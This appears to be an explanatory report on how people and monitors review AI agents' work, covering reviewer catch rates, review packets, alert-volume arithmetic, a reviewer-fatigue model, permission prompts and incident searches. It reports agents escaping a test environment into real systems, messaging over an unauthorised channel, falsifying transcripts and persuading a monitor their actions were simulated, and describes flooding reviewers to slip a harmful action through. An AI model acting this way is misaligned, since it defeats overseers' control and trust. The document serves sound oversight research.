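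Mitchell and colleagues also point to anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with a system's answer if they see it before forming their own. People who rarely do a job also gradually lose the knowledge they need to notice when a machine does it badly. A billing lead who used to set prices by hand would probably know at once that "10" is a percentage, but a successor who has only approved an agent's prices might not.

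This is a position paper based largely on research into other kinds of automation, so it doesn't measure how much each problem affects people who read traces. One easy precaution against the anchoring it describes would be for the billing lead to work out two or three prices from the plan's terms before seeing the agent's.

People and agents can also divide the work. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments that a person and a team of agents ran together. The person caught only 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. In the price migration, a person's plausibility check would miss the $70, so the company would still need the separate calculation of all 500 prices.

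### Checking without finding the error

In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, 63% compared an agent's code with the requirements, and about half found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. A controlled study from October 2026 helps explain why developers can make this comparison and still find problems hard to spot.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 participants complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it passed the automatic checks but broke a requirement. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. They resolved 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%.

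| How far participants got | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the automatic checks | 65 of 71 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Resolved it | 26 |

They resolved the other two in different ways. The biggest loss came between the first two rows, where people reran a supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its work. In one task, the code had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds. The supplied example couldn't reveal this error, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero.

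A reviewer of the price migration could make the same mistake with a spot check. On a $100 plan with "10" in the discount field, the correct price is $90, and the agent's wrong rule gives $90 too. The reviewer could check every $100 account and find no error. For a plan with list price *P* and a discount field of *d*, the two readings differ by

*d* × |*P* − 100| / 100

which is $2 on the $80 plan and $14 on the $240 plan. The best account to check is therefore one with a large number in the discount field and a plan price far from $100. But reviewers will choose it only if they already suspect that the unit might be wrong.

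Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found the defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they missed. They spent longer on tasks where they recognised the defect (10.8 minutes versus 5.8), although some of that time presumably went into the repair. A company would learn more from a list of the accounts a reviewer recalculated than from the reviewer's stated confidence.

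Knowledge of the subject mattered more than familiarity with agents. The six beginners in the programming language resolved 17% of the silent defects and the seven advanced programmers resolved 57%, while experience with agents made no detectable difference. These groups are small, but the results suggest that the billing lead would be a better reviewer than an AI specialist.

People also resolved more defects after they learned what they had missed. The share resolved rose from 28% to 51% once they had seen their results for the first three tasks. They targeted their checks better but didn't check more often. Practice may account for part of the improvement. The defects also varied in difficulty, with 8% to 75% resolved depending on the task, so the 39% figure can't be used as an estimate for other work.

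### Do replay interfaces help?

*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) presents a debugger that displays an agent's run as a conversation, with a one-sentence summary of each event and the changes to the files after each stage. The debugger can also pause a live agent, but the user study used only recorded runs. Six people used the debugger and six read the raw logs.

The two groups understood a run about equally well, with median scores of 67% and 64%. The debugger helped much more with finding bugs in the agents' harnesses. Participants found the bug in 6 of 10 attempts with the debugger and in 2 of 12 with the logs. In one run, a tool reported success but never changed the code, and the list of file changes showed the contradiction. Hutter and Pradel call the difference between the groups statistically significant, but the numbers are small. For each of the two bugs, three of five people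 found it with the debugger and one of six found it with the logs.

There is less evidence that rerunning agents from an earlier point helps people find errors. AGDebugger, the tool in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), lets a user edit an earlier message and rerun a team of agents from there. Six participants looked for errors in two failed runs, one with the full tool and one without the rerun function. They described the errors equally well with and without it. They read for about 10 of the 15 minutes before trying any edits.

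Another eight people then tried to steer the agents to the right answer, starting with a list of the errors the first group had found. Two succeeded. The eight still rated the reset function 4.9 out of 5 on average, and many felt that experimenting helped them understand the agents. It may have, but high ratings are weak evidence that a tool helps people find errors. In the price migration, someone who doesn't yet suspect the discount field wouldn't know which message to edit.

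### A review packet for 500 accounts

A review packet builds on the view that a person needs before letting a paused run continue. It adds the original requirement, the agent's assumptions, what the agent didn't look up and links into the full trace. For the price migration at step 32, it could look like this:

```
REQUIREMENT (from the original request)
  Price = plan price less the customer's discount
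  One correct notice to each of 500 customers

ASSUMPTION BY THE AGENT
  "10" in the discount field means $10     [evt_058]

NOT LOOKED UP
  Definition of the discount field

STATE          before    now    if $10   if 10%
  account_1      $80     $70      $70      $72
  account_2     $240    $230     $230     $216
  All 500 prices changed                   [full list]

EFFECTS OUTSIDE THE DATABASE
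  60 notices sent, 440 not sent            [list A]

ALERT [evt_171]
  Notice:        "$10 discount"
  Plan's terms:  "10% discount"
```

The brackets stand for links into the full trace. The price table can include its last two columns only because the alert flagged the unit. Without the alert, the packet would show the price changing from $80 to $70, which looks fine.

The packet must not make the agent's mistakes more credible. In the third Microsoft study, the researchers wrote the annotations by hand but based them on the agent's account, so requirements that the agent falsely claimed to have met got green ticks. They suspect that these ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence. The harness should tick a requirement only after it has been checked in the affected system, and otherwise mark it as unknown. A model that compiles the agent's assumptions will also miss some, so an empty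 list doesn't show that the agent made none.

The parts of the packet have very different support:

| Part | Support |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Experimental but mixed. It belonged to the best summary in the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, but in the third it didn't help people catch more errors. |
| Assumptions | Tested only together with the requirements. Two participants used them to find errors. |
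| What the agent didn't look up | Only reasonable. Participants asked for this kind of information. |
| State before and after | Some experimental support from Hutter and Pradel, whose tool also added summaries. |
| Effects outside the system | Only reasonable. Without this list, nobody can plan the corrections. |
| Alert and its evidence | Indirect. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues readily noticed faults that a failed check pointed out. |
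| Links into the full trace | Experimental but weak. They were part of the interface that may have saved time. |

Some evidence suggests that reviewers need more in the packet than the final prices. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Wang and Wang in which people gave a coding agent feedback after seeing only its visible output. No task was fully solved, because the faults lay in the code and its internal state, and different faults could produce the same output. Similarly, a wrong price could show the reviewer of the price migration that something had failed, but the reviewer would need the link to step 12 to find the cause.

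The company can test the packet before relying on it. *Task-State Governance* (2026) compares two interfaces for supervising an agent, keeping the agent's recorded steps and the timing of its errors the same for both. The company could likewise plant a wrong pricing rule in half of a set of stored migrations, then have some reviewers check the set with the packet and others check the same set with the plain trace. As in a test of a monitor, the score should include false alarms on the correct migrations.

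## How much review people can do

A good review packet makes each run quicker to read, but the total amount of reading depends mostly on how often the monitor is wrong. In an invented example, a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day, 50 of them bad, and the monitor catches 90% of the bad runs. The table shows the number of alerts per day if the monitor also flags 2% of the good runs, and if it flags only 1%.

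| | 2% false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs flagged | 45 | 45 |
| Good runs flagged | 199 | about 100 |
| All alerts | 244 | about 145 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 18% | 31% |
| Reading time at six minutes each | 24.4 hours | 14.5 hours |

Six minutes is slightly less than participants in the second Microsoft study took with the two quicker summaries. If *N* is the number of runs, *b* the share that are bad, *c* the monitor's catch rate and *f* its false alarm rate, then

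alerts = *N* × (*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Because *b* is so small here, the second term is much larger than the first. Halving the false alarm rate saves about ten hours of reading a day, compared with only about two for halving the number of bad runs. A company that improves its agents will therefore hardly reduce its reviewers' work.

The saving matters even more if each flagged run has to wait for a decision. Suppose one reviewer is on duty around the clock and handles ten alerts an hour on average. With 2% false alarms, slightly more than ten arrive each hour, so the queue keeps growing. With 1%, about six arrive. If alerts arrive at random and reading times vary in the way the simplest queueing formula assumes, the average time from alert to decision is

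1 / (10 − 6.02) hours ≈ 15 minutes

Reviewers can also misjudge the alerts they read. In the third Microsoft study, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers. At that rate, the company's reviewers would recognise about 24 of the 45 flagged bad runs, and 26 of the day's 50 bad runs would get through. Reviewers might do better than this because an alert points them to a suspicious step, or worse because four out of five alerts are false and they will soon learn to expect that.

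### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

The arithmetic so far treats the last alert of the day like the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as the alerts add up. The chance that this reviewer catches a dangerous action is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

where ℓ is the number of reviews so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews and then loses two percentage points with each further one. By the 45th review the chance is 60%, and from the 65th onwards it stays at 20%.

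Turan applied the formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, chosen to include many hard cases. Turan labelled 42 of them safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 as actions to block. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and software either allowed the action or escalated it to the reviewer, depending on a threshold. Each decision had a cost:

| Correct label | Allowed automatically | Escalated |
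|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Block | 50 | 1 |

Judged by these penalties alone, the best policy is to escalate almost everything. That result is almost inevitable, because escalating all 42 safe actions adds a penalty of 42, less than the penalty for allowing a single action that the software should have blocked. But the table assigns the same penalty to every escalation and assumes that the reviewer always decides correctly. When Turan replaced that reviewer with the one who tires, escalating everything was no longer the safest policy either.

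| Capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that pass at that rate | Dangerous actions that pass if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At an escalation rate of 64%, the software sends 80 of the 125 actions to the reviewer. It lets some dangerous actions through without review, but the reviewer spends less of the session exhausted. Above that rate, the harm from tiring the reviewer outweighs the benefit of each extra check.

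Turan assumed the fatigue curve and didn't measure it in people, so the finding that more review can reduce safety follows largely from the formula, as Turan acknowledges. The percentages also depend on the test set, where two thirds of the actions were dangerous, compared with 0.5% of the runs in the invented company. The 64% figure is therefore no guide to how much a real company should escalate. The order of the actions also affects the results. If the dangerous ones had been spread evenly through the list, the formula would give about 52% for full escalation at a capacity of 25. The reported 57% suggests that more of them came late, when the reviewer was already tired.

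Turan also measured agreement about what is risky, using three personas played by a language model: one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe, compared with 45 for the cautious one. This shows that a model's labels change with the role it is given, but it is weak evidence about how much human reviewers would disagree. They probably would disagree about many of these cases.

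The same formula can describe an attack in which someone hides one harmful action behind a stream of harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, if the software escalates 88% of the harmless actions, a stream of 50 gives the harmful one a 40% chance of approval. If it escalates only 26%, the reviewer still catches the harmful action until the stream reaches about 100. After that the reviewer tires in this case too, so a lower escalation rate makes the attack more laborious but doesn't prevent it.

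### What people do with permission prompts

The best field evidence concerns permission prompts, the requests a harness shows before the agent runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of them, up from the 93% it reported earlier.

Users could read every command and still have a high approval rate, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. That suggests they review plans more carefully, but they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach. To find out whether users catch dangerous commands, researchers have to show them some.

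Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew it was an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, since only the text had changed. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated monitor.

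| Who blocked the command | Number of commands |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and the monitor | 137 |
| Only the monitor | 800 |
| Only the tester | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and the monitor caught 89%. The testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These rates are the closest thing to a measured version of Turan's curve, and they are much lower than Turan assumed. Turan's exhausted reviewer still catches 20%, which is more than the testers caught early in a session.

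The sample is too large for chance to explain the low rate, but the rate may not apply elsewhere. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so they may have been more careless than an employee with access to a production database. The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect who the testers were, because people who click quickly get through more prompts in a session. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study in the announcement that made its monitor the default, so independent researchers should repeat it. Even if employees caught dangerous commands three times as often, they would still miss more than half of them, which is hard to reconcile with the effective oversight that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

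Many users avoid the permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips every permission check, and 62% of users have either used that mode or turned off prompts for shell commands. A company that relies on these prompts as its safeguard should check how many of its employees still see them.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of those with manual approval as containing a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated monitor. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves, perhaps for different kinds of work, and the figures cover only flagged sessions.

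People who write about agent monitoring often point to security operations centres, where analysts watch a company's network for attacks. Srikumar and Nguyen report that these analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% experience burnout. They also report that analysts routinely miss critical signals, but they give no rate. The comparison with agent monitoring is plausible, but burnout doesn't measure missed attacks.

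Reading a flagged run with a review packet also differs from approving a one-line command, since the packet gives the reviewer more information. If several people share 244 alerts, each may have only 50 or 60 to review. No study has measured how quickly people tire of reviewing flagged runs this way, so a company would have to measure it on its own reviewers.

### Anthropic's search for past incidents

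Companies also need to search stored traces after something goes wrong, sometimes far more than people could read. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first search, which covered 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which a model could have had internet access. On the first day, 23 July, Anthropic found runs that might have reached the internet, and it stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had gained access to a real organisation's systems.

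The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's own records for about three months, as members of Congress complained in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed anything either. Once someone looked for the incidents, finding them took two days. Anthropic concedes that it and its testing partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped.

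The first search was fast, but it missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic explains in a later assessment that this search was agentic, meaning that AI agents did the searching and helped decide where to look. Anthropic discovered the gap in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January, three months before the one that had seemed to be the earliest. The figure of 141,006 was an exact count of the runs on Anthropic's list, but the list was incomplete.

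Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%.
2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million.

At six minutes per item, people would have needed 920,000 hours for the second stage alone, or about 500 years of full-time work for one person. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

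Finding the known incidents is a useful check, but four cases are too few to establish a high detection rate. A search that catches half of all incidents would find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06). Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search, so an unfamiliar kind of incident would be harder to find. A run with no sign of internet access would never have reached the second stage.

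Explaining the incidents took longer than the search. In July, Anthropic called them closer to operational failures than failures of the models, because the models had been told that they had no internet access and described what they found as a simulation. By September, it had read the transcripts more closely and rerun the models from chosen points with altered evidence. It concluded that the models had tended to explain away signs that the systems were real, and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs. A company that has to report an incident within days should label its first explanation as provisional, even if it is confident about the list of affected systems.

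### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating the Hugging Face incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their access in unusual detail.

They received about 1,300 transcripts with the models' unedited reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a channel through which the agents had exchanged messages without permission. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI gave them free use of its GPT-5.6 Sol model for the analysis, and they estimate their usage was worth about $400,000.

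Their access had limits:

- They could not query the main model involved in the incident.
- They could request data from OpenAI's systems but not retrieve it themselves.
- They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which left out its safeguards and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They state that, apart from the places they mark, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

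Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 100 hours to read a transcript of two million tokens, so three people working ten hours a day for six days could not have finished two. Wijk and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading. These agents directed other agents, picked out passages for the investigators to inspect, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

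Wijk and colleagues tried to check this analysis by hand, but they often had to rely on it. They found errors and poor judgments that they had missed for some time, and they expect that others remain. The AI readers tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which may have made the agents' behaviour look more justified or more impressive than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They didn't notice it doing so, but they aren't confident that they would have. Using a different company's model as a second reader would have reduced the risk of being misled in this way, but not the other problems.

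The investigators were more systematic in checking whether they had the right transcripts. On their first two visits they had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search was bound to miss agents that used the channel for other purposes. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for agents that had used the channel and supplied 1,196 transcripts, partly overlapping with the first set. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They concluded from this that their set covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Anthropic's first search could have used a similar check, tracing each outside connection in the network logs back to a transcript.

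Even complete coverage would not have settled everything, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

The investigation shows that outsiders can learn a great deal in six days if a company cooperates. Wijk and colleagues had planned to spend only two days, and they substantially expanded and revised their account after each return visit. But the investigation isn't a model for routine review, because the analysis cost about $300 per transcript, including the work on the messages. At that price, the invented company would spend $3 million a day on its 10,000 runs, although its runs would presumably be much shorter.

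### Finding out what the reviewers miss

An operator has to decide which runs people read and how to check the rest. Random sampling is better for checking the rest than for choosing what people read. After the monitor flags 244 runs, the invented company has 9,756 left, five of them bad. If reviewers read 100 of these at random each day, which takes ten hours, they will find a bad one about every 20 days.

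Sampling works well for errors that affect many runs. If 3% of all runs shared a mistake that the monitor couldn't detect, a sample of 100 would contain at least one of them with a probability of 95% (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). It also limits how much the monitor can be missing. When *n* sampled runs are all good, the share of bad runs among the unflagged ones is probably below

3 / *n*

with 95% confidence. After one clean day, the company could still be missing almost 300 bad runs a day. After 30 clean days, the limit falls to about 10. But this assumes that reviewers recognise every bad run they read. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles.

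The evidence for sampling is indirect. Srikumar and Nguyen take the idea from network monitoring, where operators may log only one data packet in a thousand. Wijk and colleagues used sampling to check their coverage. Neither source shows how well sampling works for supervising agents, though the statistics of sampling are the same in any field.

A company can test its reviewers by planting runs or actions it knows are bad among the real alerts and counting how many the reviewers catch. These seeded test cases have the most direct support, because Anthropic used them to find the 13.6% figure, which could not be inferred from the 97% approval rate. If the test cases appeared at random points in reviewers' shifts, they would also produce a fatigue curve for the company's own reviewers.

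If reviewers catch 35 of 50 seeded cases, their real catch rate for such cases is probably between 56% and 81%. Reading the 50 cases takes five hours. Approving a seeded case must have no effect, as in Anthropic's study, and the audit log should mark the case as a test once the reviewer has decided, so that nobody later mistakes it for a real incident. Reviewers should also see their results, since such feedback seems to have helped the programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. Seeded cases may be easier to spot than real failures, so a good score is less informative than a bad one.

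### Giving people fewer alerts

Triage by reversibility means reviewing irreversible actions first. Suppose that 60 of the company's 244 alerts concern payments or messages to customers, and the other 184 concern changes that it can reverse. The harness could pause the first group, which takes six hours to review, and let the rest go ahead, with review the next morning. This follows from the earlier rule for when to pause, since delaying review does little harm if the damage can be reversed. It works only if someone has checked that the old data exists, and if no irreversible action depends on the change before the review, as the notices did in the price migration.

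Companies already do some of this triage. Anthropic lets its coding agent read files and edit those in the project without calling the monitor, because users can review the edits through version control. For high-stakes changes to production systems, it still recommends that people review the actions themselves. Srikumar and Nguyen would apply the same idea to whole deployments, with more monitoring for an agent that checks loan applications than for one that summarises meetings. These practices are sensible, but none of these sources compares results with and without triage.

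Grouping alerts saves time when they share a cause. If the monitor had flagged each of the 18 wrong batches in the price migration, a reviewer could have settled all of them by checking the pricing rule once. Similarly, in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, four of the seven runs involved attacked the same target in the same test. Users readily reject plans, which offers some support for asking people fewer, larger questions, though plans differ from prompts in other ways. But when alerts are grouped, one careless approval covers every case in the group. The screen should therefore show the cases that differ most from the rest, and the harness should remove a case from the group if its data changes.

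A second automated reader can remove many false alarms before a person sees them. Anthropic's two-pass monitor, described earlier, cut false alarms by about 95% and kept about 89% of the dangerous actions that the first pass had caught. If a second reader did equally well on the invented company's alerts, the day would look like this:

| | First reader only | With a second reader |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 199 | 9 |
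| Bad runs that reach a person | 45 | 40 |
| Bad runs missed before review | 5 | 10 |
| Reading time | 24.4 hours | 4.9 hours |

Reading time falls by four fifths, but twice as many bad runs never reach a person. This could still be better if reviewers read 49 alerts more carefully than they would read 244. Monitoring need not require a prohibitive amount of computing. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, Anthropic reduced the computing overhead of another safety classifier from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a heavier analysis only on what the check flagged.

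A person adds little as a second reviewer of single commands. Anthropic's monitor missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. Adding the testers would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Two automated monitors help most if they have different weaknesses. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the most serious of its four incidents, the monitor flagged about 1% of the agent's actions. The agent had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this claim. With the agent's reasoning removed, the same monitor flagged about 50%. But in another of the incidents, the monitor would probably have found nothing if the agent hadn't written about the harm it was causing. An operator could run one monitor with the agent's reasoning and one without, and escalate when either raises an alarm. That would catch more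 but also raise more false alarms.

### Limiting how many agents run

If the alerts still exceed what people can read, the company can run fewer agents. Two reviewers who each read for five hours a day can handle 100 alerts at six minutes each. At the original rate of 244 alerts per 10,000 runs, that allows about 4,100 runs a day:

100 / 0.0244 ≈ 4,100

With the second automated reader, the same two people could cover about 20,000. The company should raise the limit only after it has measured the lower alert rate, and it should use seeded cases to confirm that reviewers still catch enough.

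There is little evidence on how much one person can review. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four sessions open and checks on them when needed, but goes back to approving each step when the work affects other teams. This is only one person's habit, and it doesn't show how many errors he misses. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight "that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among its failures of concern. The tests that led to the Hugging Face incident involved tens of thousands of agents, far more than any team could have followed.

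The company also has to decide what happens when an alert arrives and no reviewer is free. Anthropic's harness asks the user what to do after the monitor has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in one session. If the agent is running with no user available, the harness ends the run.
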